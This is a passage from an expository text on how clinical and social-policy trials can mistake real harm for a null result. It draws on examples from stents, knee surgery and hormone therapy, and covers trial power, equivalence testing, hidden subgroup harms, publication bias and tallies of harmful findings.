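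Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues (2007) report the COURAGE trial in *Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease*. The trial assigned 1,149 patients to PCI plus intensive drug treatment and 1,138 to the drug treatment alone. Over a median of 4.6 years, 211 patients in the PCI group and 202 in the other group died or had a heart attack. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.27.

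COURAGE was designed to detect a 22% reduction in its main outcome, death or heart attack. The interval ran from a 13% reduction to a 27% increase, so it excluded the 22% reduction. A 27% increase would mean about four more patients per 100 dying or having a heart attack. The trial therefore did not exclude a relative harm as large as the one in CRASH, at least on its main outcome. For deaths alone, the estimate was 13% fewer, with an interval from 35% fewer to 16% more.

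The estimate also changes direction when the definition of an event changes slightly. PCI can itself trigger a heart attack, and when Boden and colleagues excluded heart attacks around the time of a procedure, the hazard ratio fell to 0.90 (0.73 to 1.10). Neither estimate is significant, but an overall effect near zero could combine an early harm with a later benefit.

ISCHEMIA, a later and larger trial, narrowed the range of plausible effects. It assigned 2,588 patients to an invasive strategy, with stents or bypass surgery where suitable, and 2,591 to drugs first. Its main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and several other serious heart problems. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.08, which rules out a reduction in hazard of more than 20% and an increase of more than 8%, averaged over the whole follow-up.

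However, NEJM Journal Watch reports that 66% of the PCI patients in COURAGE were free of angina (chest pain) after one year, compared with 58% of the other patients, but that the gap had shrunk to 74% against 72% by five years. The patients knew whether they had had the procedure, so a placebo effect could explain part of the early difference.

ORBITA was the first trial to compare percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) for stable angina with a placebo procedure. All the patients first spent six weeks having their medication adjusted. The researchers then assigned 105 to PCI and 95 to the placebo procedure, and measured how much longer each patient could exercise on a treadmill six weeks later. According to *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, the PCI group gained 16.6 seconds more than the placebo group (confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds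 more). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 30 seconds, which is inside that interval, so it ruled out a gain of more than 42 seconds but not one of 30. NEJM Journal Watch adds that blood supply to the heart, measured by a stress scan, improved significantly.

ORBITA-2 tested the same question in patients who were taking little or no angina medication, and the result was different. The American College of Cardiology's *ORBITA-2* (2024) describes 151 patients who had PCI and 150 who had a placebo procedure. The average angina score, where lower is better, was 2.9 with PCI and 5.6 with placebo, and the odds of a better score were 2.21 times as high with PCI. The American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2023) gives an interval of 1.41 to 3.47 for this odds ratio, which is entirely above 1, the value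 for no effect. Average exercise time was also about a minute longer with PCI.

The two trials are compatible. A stent relieves less pain in patients whose drugs already control it, so its effect depends on what else the patient is taking. People who concluded from ORBITA that stents don't relieve angina had treated an imprecise null as proof of no effect. Still, no large trial has shown that stents prevent deaths in stable disease. Doctors slowly cut back on stents for stable disease after COURAGE. In a large US registry, PCI for patients without an acute problem fell by about a third between 2010 and 2014.

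### Keyhole surgery for arthritic knees

In arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis, a surgeon rinses out the joint and trims damaged cartilage through small cuts. Surgeons reasoned that this relieved pain by removing debris and inflammatory substances, and many patients said they felt better afterwards. But people tend to have surgery when their pain is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

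A trial at a veterans' hospital in Houston, published in 2002, compared two knee treatments, trimming tissue and rinsing alone, with sham surgery, in which the surgeon only made the cuts. The trimming group had 59 patients, the rinse-only group 61, and the sham group 60. Two years later, their average pain scores on a scale from 0 to 100 were 51.4, 53.7 and 51.6, respectively. The published spread of scores rules out an average difference of more than about 9 points in either direction between trimming and sham surgery. The investigators considered that enough to exclude any worthwhile effect on pain, so by their standard this is an informative null result.

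A Canadian trial of 178 patients, published in 2008, reached a similar result without a sham operation. Patients who had surgery as well as physiotherapy and medication scored 23 points better on a 2,400-point scale of pain, stiffness and function than patients who had physiotherapy and medication alone. The confidence interval ran from 208 points better to 161 points worse. In 2004, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had already stopped paying for operations done only for arthritis pain.

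Neither trial could rule out rare complications. If surgery caused a dangerous blood clot in one patient in 300, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the 120 Houston patients who had a real operation would get one. Even a small risk of this kind would make an operation that doesn't relieve pain harmful on balance.

### Hormone therapy: benefit and harm in the same trial

Doctors have long prescribed hormones for hot flushes and other symptoms of the menopause, which they treat well. By the 1990s many doctors also prescribed them to prevent heart disease. In observational studies, women who took hormones had less heart disease, and oestrogen improved cholesterol levels, another surrogate.

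The Women's Health Initiative tested hormones for prevention in two US trials of women aged 50 to 79. One trial gave oestrogen plus a progestin to 8,506 women and a placebo to 8,102. The other, in women who had undergone a hysterectomy, gave oestrogen alone to 5,310 and a placebo to 5,429. The table shows the differences from placebo in the main reports of 2002 and 2004, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Oestrogen plus progestin | Oestrogen alone |
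|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 29% more (2% more to 63% more) | 9% fewer (25% fewer to 12% more) |
| Stroke | 41% more (7% more to 85% more) | 39% more (10% more to 77% more) |
| Breast cancer | 26% more (0% to 59% more) | 23% fewer (41% fewer to 1% more) |
| Hip fracture | 34% fewer (55% fewer to 2% fewer) | 39% fewer (59% fewer to 9% fewer) |
| Death from any cause | 2% fewer (18% fewer to 18% more) | 4% more (12% fewer to 22% more) |

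As a way to prevent heart disease, the combined pill looks like a true sign reversal and oestrogen alone looks like a null. Both prevent hip fractures, so an overall judgement of the results in this table requires weighing strokes against broken hips. The absolute numbers are also small. For every 10,000 women, the combined pill led to about eight more strokes and five fewer hip fractures a year.

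The women's age also complicates the findings, because they were 63 on average, older than most women who start hormones for symptoms. When the investigators combined the two trials in 2007, women who had reached menopause less than ten years earlier had 24% less coronary heart disease on hormones (confidence interval 50% less to 16% more). Women at least 20 years past menopause had 28% more (3% to 58% more). The trend across the groups was statistically significant, but the reduction among women closest to menopause was not.

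Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002, and the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the labels. Many younger women with severe symptoms then went without a treatment that would probably have helped them. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings, and the first revised labels followed in early 2026. The agency kept the warning that oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. Officials also said that women who start within ten years of the menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as half. In the combined analysis of the Women's Health Initiative, the confidence interval for coronary disease reaches a halving of risk only at its most favourable end.

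The label change does not mean that hormones prevent chronic disease overall. In 2022 the USPSTF gave both kinds of hormone therapy a grade D for that purpose, and its recommendation explicitly excluded the treatment of symptoms. A woman deciding whether to take hormones for hot flushes is asking about a different outcome, often at a different age.

### Why some trials could detect harm

The stents improved a surrogate, as the harmful treatments did, so reliance on surrogates does not by itself explain the harm. In COURAGE, stents reduced the average narrowing from 82% of the artery's width to about 2%. Success on a surrogate shows that a treatment is active, but not which way it will move the outcome that matters. An active treatment can do harm through an effect that nobody is monitoring.

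Measuring the right outcome was therefore essential. Earlier trials of encainide and flecainide had counted extra heartbeats, which the drugs reduced. But measuring deaths is only useful if enough of them occur. The table gives the number of events and the 95% interval for each of the large trials.

| Trial and outcome | Events | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, deaths | 78 | 60% more | 350% more |
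| ATBC, lung cancers | 876 | 3% more | 36% more |
| CARET, lung cancers | 388 | 4% more | 57% more |
| CRASH, deaths within two weeks | 1,945 | 9% more | 27% more |
| COURAGE, deaths and heart attacks | 413 | 13% fewer | 27% more |
| ISCHEMIA, serious heart problems | 670 | 20% fewer | 8% more |

In CAST, 78 deaths were enough to show harm because the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The steroids in CRASH increased deaths by 18%, which is much harder to detect. If stents had increased deaths and heart attacks by 18%, a trial with as many events as COURAGE would have had only about a 40% chance of finding statistically significant harm, and the result would probably have been reported as no difference.

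The ISCHEMIA trial makes a harm of that size unlikely for stents, but no comparable trial exists for knee surgery. The two knee trials had 358 patients between them and measured pain and function, so they could not have detected a slight increase in the risk of death from the operation.

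## How real harm comes to be recorded as no effect

Trials much larger than the two knee-surgery studies can also miss harm. They may test only for benefit or not record the outcome that gets worse, or some people's losses may cancel out other people's gains. Investigators who do find harm may never publish it.

### Most trials have little power

Achieved power is the probability that a trial detects an intervention's true effect, which may be much smaller than the effect the investigators hoped for. Nobody can calculate it for a single trial without knowing the true effect, but *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimates how it varies across 23,747 trials in Cochrane's database. The paper divides each trial's main estimate by its standard error. If no treatment had any effect, these ratios would have a standard deviation of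 1. The actual ratios vary more, and the extra spread indicates how far true effects tend to lie from zero.

The table gives their results. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the true effect, whether good or bad, divided by the standard error of its estimate. The last column is 100% minus the power.

| Percentile of trials | Signal-to-noise ratio | Power | Chance of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
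| 10th | 0.14 | 5% | 95% |
| 25th | 0.37 | 7% | 93% |
| 50th (median) | 0.84 | 13% | 87% |
| 75th | 1.72 | 41% | 59% |
| 90th | 3.01 | 85% | 15% |

The trials' average power is 28%, and about 88% of them fall short of 80%, the usual minimum target. With an ordinary two-sided test, power depends on the size of the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, but not its sign, so a trial of a harmful treatment with the median ratio would produce a null result 87 times in 100. Raising that trial's power to 80% would take about eleven times as many participants.

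Van Zwet and colleagues point out that investigators usually choose a sample large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit, and then the treatment does less than they hoped, so this doesn't mean they plan their trials badly. Many of the effects these trials miss may therefore be too small to matter. But a harm can matter even when it is much smaller than the hoped-for benefit, particularly if the outcome is death.

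### Two estimates of zero

Suppose two trials of a reading programme both estimate an effect of exactly zero. The first has a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.03 standard deviations of the test score, and the second from −0.30 to +0.30. The first trial would need about 17,000 pupils and the second about 170. A summary might list both as "no effect", but if 0.10 is the smallest difference that matters, only the first is an informative null. The second is compatible with a loss three times that size.

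An equivalence test makes this comparison formal. Investigators start from the hypothesis that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than zero as in an ordinary test, and check whether the data contradict it. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, they choose a margin in advance, here 0.10, and test separately whether the effect is above −0.10 and whether it is below +0.10. They can claim equivalence only if the estimate passes both tests, which at the 5% level means it has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit.

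The first trial has a standard error of 0.015, so its estimate is 6.5 standard errors from each limit and it passes easily. The second has a standard error of 0.15, so its estimate is only 0.65 standard errors from each limit. It fails, with a P value of 0.26 on both tests. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between the limits gives the same answer. The first trial's interval (−0.025 to +0.025) fits, but the second's (−0.25 to +0.25) extends past both limits.

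A trial can fail an equivalence test because it is too small, so failure is not evidence of an effect. The second trial could not have passed whatever its estimate, because its 90% interval is wider than the gap between the equivalence limits. With these limits, a trial needs about 3,400 pupils for an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is zero. The result also depends on the margin, and the second trial would pass with a margin of 0.30. Investigators who choose the margin after seeing the data can therefore present almost any null result as proof of equivalence.

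### Designs that cannot find harm

A one-sided test for benefit can show only that the intervention is better than the comparator. In the 100-pupil reading trial, where the standard error is 2 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate above +3.3 points. Any lower estimate counts as a failure to show benefit, even one of −8 points, which is four standard errors in the harmful direction and has a one-sided P value of 0.99997. A two-sided test would have a second boundary at −3.9 points, so the same estimate would count as significant harm. The monitoring board of the heart-rhythm trial CAST added such a boundary before enrolment began.

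Readers can still spot the harm if the investigators publish the estimate and its standard error. A one-sided confidence interval is less useful, because it would run from −11.3 points with no upper limit and so would not rule out a large benefit. A one-sided test is reasonable for a new intervention that nobody will adopt without evidence of benefit. It is harder to defend for one already in use, because people may keep using it if it has merely failed to show a benefit.

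In a non-inferiority trial, investigators accept in advance that the new treatment may be somewhat less effective, usually because it is cheaper or easier to take. Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug counts as non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for the difference in cure rates lies above −10. In a trial with 850 patients in each group, the new drug cures 75%, a difference of −5 points with an interval from −9 to −1. It is non-inferior by the trial's rule and also significantly worse than the standard drug.

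If a guideline then describes the new drug as "as good as" the old one, readers will not learn that it cures five fewer patients per 100. The losses can also accumulate if the new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial. If the same thing happens twice more, the cure rate falls from 80% to 65%, even though every drug passed its trial.

Stopping for futility can hide harm in a two-sided trial as well. Investigators look at the results partway through and stop if the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. For example, a trial of 800 pupils might have about 81% power to detect a 2-point gain or loss. Its investigators might plan to stop halfway if the chance of eventually finding a significant benefit is below 20%, assuming the remaining pupils gain the hoped-for 2 points. The trial would then stop if the programme group were more than 0.07 points behind, but the harm would not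 be significant at that stage unless the group were more than 1.96 points behind.

A halfway estimate of −1.5 would therefore stop the trial for futility with an interval from −3.5 to +0.5, which is a null result. If the programme's true effect is −2 points, the trial will almost always stop halfway, and the chance of recording significant harm drops from 81% to about 52%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not treat stopping for futility as a reason to call a trial inconclusive, so their list could include results like this simply as reversals.

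The ethical case for stopping anyway is strong. Participants join a trial in the hope that the treatment might help, and they have not agreed to keep taking something that looks useless or harmful so that researchers can prove how harmful it is. The money could also pay for a more promising trial. The case for continuing is strongest when many people outside the trial already receive the treatment, because weak evidence of harm may not persuade their doctors to stop. Investigators can sometimes reduce the conflict by ending the treatment but still following everyone already enrolled, which adds information without exposing anyone else.

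### Harms that nobody looked for

In *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, Stegenga (2016) argues that researchers design medical trials to detect benefits at the expense of detecting harms. He distinguishes a trial's power to find a benefit from its power to find a harm, which can be far lower. He cites Tsang, Colley and Lynd, who calculated that trials reporting no statistically significant serious harms had between 7% and 37% power to detect such harms.

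One reason trials miss harm is that they often leave out elderly people, pregnant women and patients with other illnesses, who are more likely to suffer side effects. One large trial excluded anyone with a disorder that the investigator thought would put them at increased risk. This protects them, but doctors may later prescribe the drug to similar patients. Some trials also give everyone the drug for a period before random assignment and drop those who do badly on it.

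The choice of outcome can also dilute the evidence of a harm. Stegenga's main example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. The main outcome in RECORD, the manufacturer's large trial, combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital admissions for any cardiovascular reason, many of which probably had nothing to do with the drug.

A trial can miss real harm when it combines an outcome the drug affects with outcomes it doesn't. Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 2% to 3%, and another 20% of patients in each group go to hospital for heart problems unrelated to the drug. With 2,000 patients in each group, a trial that compares heart attacks alone has about a 53% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. If it compares the combined outcome, 23% against 22%, the chance falls to about 12%.

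Measuring instruments can also be too crude to detect harm. The Hamilton scale, a standard questionnaire in antidepressant trials, gives 3 points for suicidal ideas and 4 for an attempt, so a patient whose occasional suicidal thoughts become severe and frequent can still score 3. Other harms appear only after most trials have ended. Stegenga cites evidence that the attention-deficit drug methylphenidate stunts children's growth by up to 2 cm, an effect researchers found only after three years of treatment.

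He concludes that medicine systematically underestimates harm. His examples are good evidence that medicine can underestimate harm, but he chose them to make his case, and the harm from rosiglitazone remains disputed. The FDA eased its restrictions on the drug in 2013, after deciding that the data did not show more heart attacks than with standard diabetes drugs. Some harms are too rare for any affordable trial to detect. If none of 300 participants has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be about 1%.

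The gaps are wider in trials of behavioural programmes, partly because people assume that advice and counselling are safe. *Adverse event recording failed to reflect potential harms* (Papaioannou, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) examined the protocols of 151 British trials of psychological, lifestyle and behavioural interventions. Investigators stated plans to record non-serious adverse events in only 95 protocols and serious ones in 89. They listed any expected events in only 22. In 15, they stated that they would not record non-serious events, and the few who gave a reason typically said that a behavioural intervention was unlikely to do harm.

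A trial that records adverse events can still miss harms if it takes its definition from drug trials. The standard definition, an "untoward medical occurrence", would not cover a child teased by classmates for being in a programme for overweight pupils. *Recording harms in randomized controlled trials of behavior change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature and found eight kinds of harm: physical, psychological, social, cultural, environmental, economic, wider inequality, and opportunity cost. Group programmes for people with drug problems can introduce them to others who teach them worse habits. Opportunity cost includes the mathematics lesson that pupils miss because of a reading programme.

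A behavioural programme can also worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. England's Young People's Development Programme aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, but the evaluation found more pregnancies among participants than in the comparison group. It was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The evaluators detected the increase because they had set out to measure pregnancy. If participants had become more anxious or done worse at school, an evaluation that counted only pregnancies would have missed it.

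Looking harder for harms produces more false alarms. A trial that tests 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significantly worse, even if the intervention does nothing. Recording every illness in a trial of elderly people also takes a lot of work and yields mostly irrelevant events. In *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions*, Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024) warn about both this wasted effort and missed harms. They describe two patterns that investigators could plan for: a rebound, in which the target behaviour gets worse, and risk compensation, in which people improve one behaviour and then neglect another. Choosing a few plausible harms before the trial starts seems a better use of effort than recording everything.

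### Averages that hide harm to some people

Even a perfect trial with unlimited participants can hide harm if the intervention helps some people and hurts others. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 60% survive without it. The average effect is zero, so a null result is correct. But the share harmed, meaning the proportion who end up worse off than they would have without the treatment, could be anything from 0 to 40%.

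Suppose we knew whether each of 100 patients would survive with the treatment and without it. Let *a* be the number who would survive either way, *b* the number who would survive only with the treatment, *c* the number who would survive only without it, and *d* the number who would die either way.

- Sixty survive with the treatment, so *a* + *b* = 60.
- Sixty survive without it, so *a* + *c* = 60, and therefore *b* = *c*. The treatment kills as many people as it saves.
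- All four groups add up to 100. Since *a* = 60 − *c* and *b* = *c*, this leaves *d* = 40 − *c*.

Neither *c* nor *d* can be negative, so *c* must lie between 0 and 40. The trial would look the same in each of these cases:

| Case | Survive either way | Saved | Harmed | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects nobody | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
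| Largest possible share harmed | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

More generally, the share harmed is at least the survival rate without treatment minus the rate with it, or zero if that difference is negative. It is at most the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it, whichever is smaller. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share harmed the "fraction negatively affected" and applies the bounds to tests of website designs. If the click rate on a link is 50% under both the old design and the new one, the change might have put off nobody, or it might have put off half of all users and won over the other half.

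Information about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease, and that survival is 95% in the mild group and 25% in the severe group, with or without treatment. The overall rate is still 60%, but the treatment can harm at most 5% of the mild group and 25% of the severe group, or 15% overall. Suppose instead that treatment raises survival from 50% to 90% in one half and lowers it from 70% to 30% in the other. The overall rate is again 60% with or without treatment, but the treatment must harm at least 20% of all patients.

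Kallus tried this method on a French experiment that gave unemployed people either publicly or privately run job counselling. Moving everyone from the private to the public service would slightly increase the number back in work within six months. The smallest possible share of people harmed by the move was zero when calculated without data on participants' characteristics, but above zero with those data, even after allowing for sampling error. The move would therefore harm some people even though it looks mildly beneficial on average, but the method cannot identify them all.

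The upper limits are usually too high. For the treatment to harm 40% of patients in the survival example, it would have to determine whether 80 in every 100 live or die, and the other 20 would all have to survive either way. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, argue that people who do well with a treatment tend to do well without it too, because they are healthier to begin with. If patients' outcomes with and without treatment are not negatively correlated, the limit falls from 40% to 24%. With a correlation of 0.5, the share harmed would be 12%.

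The same reasoning can also rule out zero harm. Wu and colleagues calculate that a treatment that raises survival from 25% to 50% must still harm someone unless the correlation is at least 0.58. But nobody can measure the correlation, because no patient is both treated and untreated. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) objects that conclusions based on such untestable assumptions are unreliable.

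In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) try to learn a little more from the random assignment itself. In their example, a doctor offers three of six smokers a payment for quitting. Two of the three quit, compared with one of the three who got no offer. The bounds allow the payment to have discouraged zero, one or two of the six from quitting. There are 20 ways to choose which three get the offer. If the payment helps four smokers and discourages two, 12 of the 20 would produce the observed result. If it discourages nobody, helps two and makes no difference to the other four, 8 of the 20 would.

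The data therefore slightly favour two people harmed, but they don't rule out the alternatives. If the payment affected nobody, 9 of the 20 assignments would produce the same result. Christy and Kowalski describe the evidence as weak.

Statisticians also disagree about whether decision-makers should consider the share of people harmed. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call treatment decisions based on unobservable outcomes "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain how such decisions can lead to more deaths. Suppose a treatment saves 30 of every 100 patients and kills 20 others. A doctor who counts a death caused by treatment as twice as bad as a death from withholding it would not treat, and ten more patients in every 100 would die.

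In a later exchange with defenders of the approach, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that both ways of defining harm lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues, in reply to Dawid and Senn, that caring about what would have happened otherwise is logically coherent and that statisticians should not tell people what to value. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) further divides the share of people harmed by whether a treatment hurts them directly or through an intermediate effect.

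The average effect is enough if the only question is whether to give everyone a treatment and all deaths count equally. The share of people harmed matters more when doctors might be able to identify those at risk, or when officials impose a measure on people who did not ask for it. A trial with an average effect of zero does not show that an intervention harms no one.

### Harmful results that never appear

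Unpublished results can make a harmful intervention look useless or even helpful. Suppose 20 school districts each run the 100-pupil trial of a programme that truly lowers scores by 2 points. By chance, about three would get an estimate above zero. If only those three publish, their average will be about +1 point, with a pooled 95% interval from roughly −1.2 to +3.3. A review of the published trials would find a null result leaning towards benefit.

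This probably led to more deaths from heart-rhythm drugs. In a British trial in 1980, nine of 48 heart-attack patients given the drug lorcainide died, compared with one of 47 given a placebo. The investigators thought the difference was due to chance and did not publish the results until 1993, four years after CAST found the same danger in similar drugs.

According to Stegenga, researchers publish only a small minority of first-in-human studies, the initial safety tests of new drugs. Drugs that look dangerous at that stage rarely go on to larger trials, so evidence about them tends to stay private. More than 50 drugs of the same broad type as rosiglitazone had failed in testing by 2010, many because of toxicity, but their developers published few details. Scientists assessing a similar drug would therefore have underestimated how likely it was to cause harm.

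Even when a trial is published, the journal article may leave out harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the detailed guide to the reporting standard for trials, describes a comparison of cancer trials' journal articles with the data the investigators had submitted to the US National Cancer Institute. The articles under-reported mild side effects and reported severe ones inconsistently. In a separate review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events, and nearly half gave none on patients who dropped out because of them.

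*Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) examined seven earlier assessments, each covering between 10 and 205 trials, and found that compliance with the reporting standard for harms was generally inadequate. Reviewers can sometimes recover what is missing by obtaining the original data. Mayo-Wilson cites a review of spinal fusion surgery that did so and found important differences between the published and unpublished data on harms.

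### What a report has to include

To tell an informative null from an uninformative one, a reader needs the following from a trial report:

- the estimate and a two-sided confidence interval for each main outcome, in meaningful units, along with the comparator;
- the smallest benefit and the smallest harm that the investigators considered important, chosen before they saw the results;
- whether the test was one-sided, what the non-inferiority margin was, and whether and why the trial stopped early;
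- which harms the investigators looked for, how and for how long, with the number of cases in each group even when it is zero;
- whom they excluded, including anyone they dropped before random assignment, and how many participants withdrew because of side effects;
- a link to the original plan, so that readers can check whether any outcomes have gone missing.

For the 100-pupil reading trial, reporting that "the programme had no significant effect (P = 0.62)" leaves out almost all of this information. A more useful version would be: "Pupils in the programme scored 1 point higher than the others (95% interval −2.9 to +4.9). We had decided beforehand that a difference of 2 points in either direction would matter. We did not measure results in other subjects." Readers can then see that the programme might help or harm pupils' reading, and that the trial did not test their mathematics.

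## How often interventions truly do harm

The school district could interpret its null result better if it knew how often similar programmes leave pupils worse off. Counts that merge null and harmful results can't provide that figure. A few researchers have counted harmful results separately, and their figures range from about 3% of results in crime prevention to a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's websites. Both the interventions and the precision of the experiments differ, and a precise experiment can detect harm that would look like no effect in a small one.

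### Crime prevention

In 2014 two criminologists published a tally of harmful effects from programmes meant to stop people offending, based on 15 systematic reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. The reviews covered 574 studies, all with a comparison group, of programmes such as boot camps, drug courts and anti-bullying lessons. Of the 645 effects on offending, 22 (3.4%) were significantly harmful, 60.6% were null and 36% were significantly beneficial.

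Chance could have produced many of the 22 harmful results. A programme that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of a harmful result, so if all 645 true effects were zero, we would expect about 16 harmful results, and 22 or more would occur a little under one time in ten. But 36% of the results were beneficial, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance, so many of these programmes evidently work, and programmes that work rarely produce harmful results. Chance would therefore produce fewer than 16. If 60% of the true effects were zero, it would account for about 10 of the 22.

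The harmful results were concentrated in a few kinds of programme. In Scared Straight, young people visit a prison, where inmates confront them with the reality of prison life. Two of its seven studies found significantly more offending. The other five were null, but their estimates were all in the direction of harm, and the seven studies combined showed harm. A tally of significant results would list two harms and five nulls, although the most likely explanation is that the programme is harmful. Boot camps had 5 harmful results in 32 studies. Drug courts also had 5, but in a review of 154 studies, which found that they reduced reoffending by 12% on average. Seven kinds of programme, including mentoring and cognitive behavioural therapy for offenders, had no harmful results.

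The tally leaves out some known harm. It omits the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study because none of the 15 reviews included it. Boys in that American programme were still doing worse than the comparison group decades later. The criminologists also used the latest follow-up of each study, so they didn't count harm that had faded by then. But they obtained the original reports of 20 of the 22 harmful studies, and 10 of those also reported null or beneficial results on other outcomes, so some of the programmes may not have done net harm.

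Fifteen of the 22 came from dissertations and unpublished government reports. Anyone who had searched only published work would have found seven.

### New treatments against established ones

Medicine has better data because some public funders keep a complete record of the trials they pay for. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four of these records, covering 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Most of the trials tested cancer treatments. The records included unpublished trials, so failures were not left out.

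Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and slightly fewer than half did worse. On average, the new treatments reduced the main bad outcome by about 9% (99% interval 5% to 12%) and deaths by about 5% (2% to 8%).

"Slightly less than half did worse" counts every estimate that favored the old treatment, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. A new treatment exactly as good as the old one would come out worse in about half of its trials by chance, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

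Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, sorted results into finer categories. For 85 comparisons from 51 trials funded by Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme, they checked each 95% confidence interval against the smallest difference the investigators had planned to detect. They set their results alongside those of 654 comparisons from US cancer trials, which Djulbegovic's team had classified similarly, using a 20% change in either direction as the smallest important difference.

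| Result for the new treatment | US cancer trials | UK trials |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 176 (27%) | 16 (19%) |
| Null, important benefit still possible | 84 (13%) | 15 (18%) |
| Null, important benefit and harm both excluded | 12 (2%) | 19 (22%) |
| Null, important benefit and harm both still possible | 218 (33%) | 20 (24%) |
| Null, important harm still possible | 119 (18%) | 11 (13%) |
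| Significantly worse | 45 (7%) | 4 (5%) |

Only the third row contains informative nulls, and the US trials produced just 12. One of the UK trials compared short-term counselling for depression with ordinary care from a family doctor. The investigators had decided that a difference of 3.5 points on a depression questionnaire would matter. After a year, the patients who had counselling scored 1.2 points worse, with an interval from 1.6 points better to 3.9 points worse. This interval rules out an important benefit but not an important harm, so the trial belongs in the fifth row.

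The fourth and fifth rows show how often harm could have gone undetected. The new treatment was significantly worse in 7% of the US comparisons, and in another 52% the result was null but an important harm was still possible. In the UK trials, the figures were 5% and 36%.

Very large trials found significant harm about as often. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 such trials. The main outcome differed significantly between groups in 41, of which 33 favoured the intervention, so the other 8 (7% of all 120) favoured the control. For deaths from all causes, 18 trials significantly favoured the intervention and 4 significantly favoured the control.

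The rate may be somewhat higher for practices that doctors already use. Of the reversals in Qureshi's thesis, roughly 112 had a significant main outcome. If those include all 52 practices that turned out better than expected, then an established practice did significantly worse than its comparator in about 60 of the 611 trials, or 10%.

### Website experiments

Software companies test changes to their websites by randomly showing some users the old version and others the new one. These A/B tests are randomised trials with very large samples. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, about a third made no significant difference, and about a third made it worse.

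The thirds that people still quote rest on little data. The team's platform ran 2 experiments in the 2007 fiscal year, 8 in 2008 and 44 in 2009. If the estimate came from all 54, a third would have a 95% interval from about 21% to 46%. Kohavi and colleagues concede that teams tend to test the ideas they are less sure about, but reply that Amazon routinely tests every new feature and still sees fewer than half succeed. This reasonably answers the concern about the success rate, but it doesn't show how many of Amazon's failures were harmful.

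Some of the harms were also tiny by medical standards. When Microsoft tried adding three shopping offers to the MSN home page, clicks fell by 0.35%. The test ran on 5% of the page's US users for 12 days, enough to make the drop statistically significant. The lost clicks were worth more than the advertising would have earned. A trial with a few hundred participants could not detect a change of that size.

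*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) analyses a larger set of website tests, with 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform, and estimates that about 70% of the true effects were zero. An earlier analysis by Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, put the share at about 75%. If 70% is right, at most 30% of the changes could have done harm, and fewer if some of them helped. Microsoft's third is the share of *results* that were flat, so it is not directly comparable with these estimates of how many *true effects* were zero. The two kinds of figure can differ a great deal even when the underlying effects are the same.

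### The same interventions in small and large trials

Suppose researchers test many school programmes whose true effects follow a normal distribution. The average effect is +0.05 standard deviations of the test score, and the standard deviation of the effects is 0.10 on the same scale. Zero is therefore half a standard deviation of the effects below the average. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie below that point, so 31% of the programmes do harm.

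Now suppose every trial has about 400 pupils, which gives a standard error of 0.10. Sampling error adds to the real differences between programmes, so the estimates vary more than the true effects do. The standard deviation of the estimates is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.141. A result is significantly harmful if the estimate is below −0.196, which is 1.96 standard errors below zero. That threshold is 1.74 standard deviations below the average estimate, so 4% of estimates fall below it. Another 15% are above +0.196 and count as significant benefits, and the remaining 81% are null.

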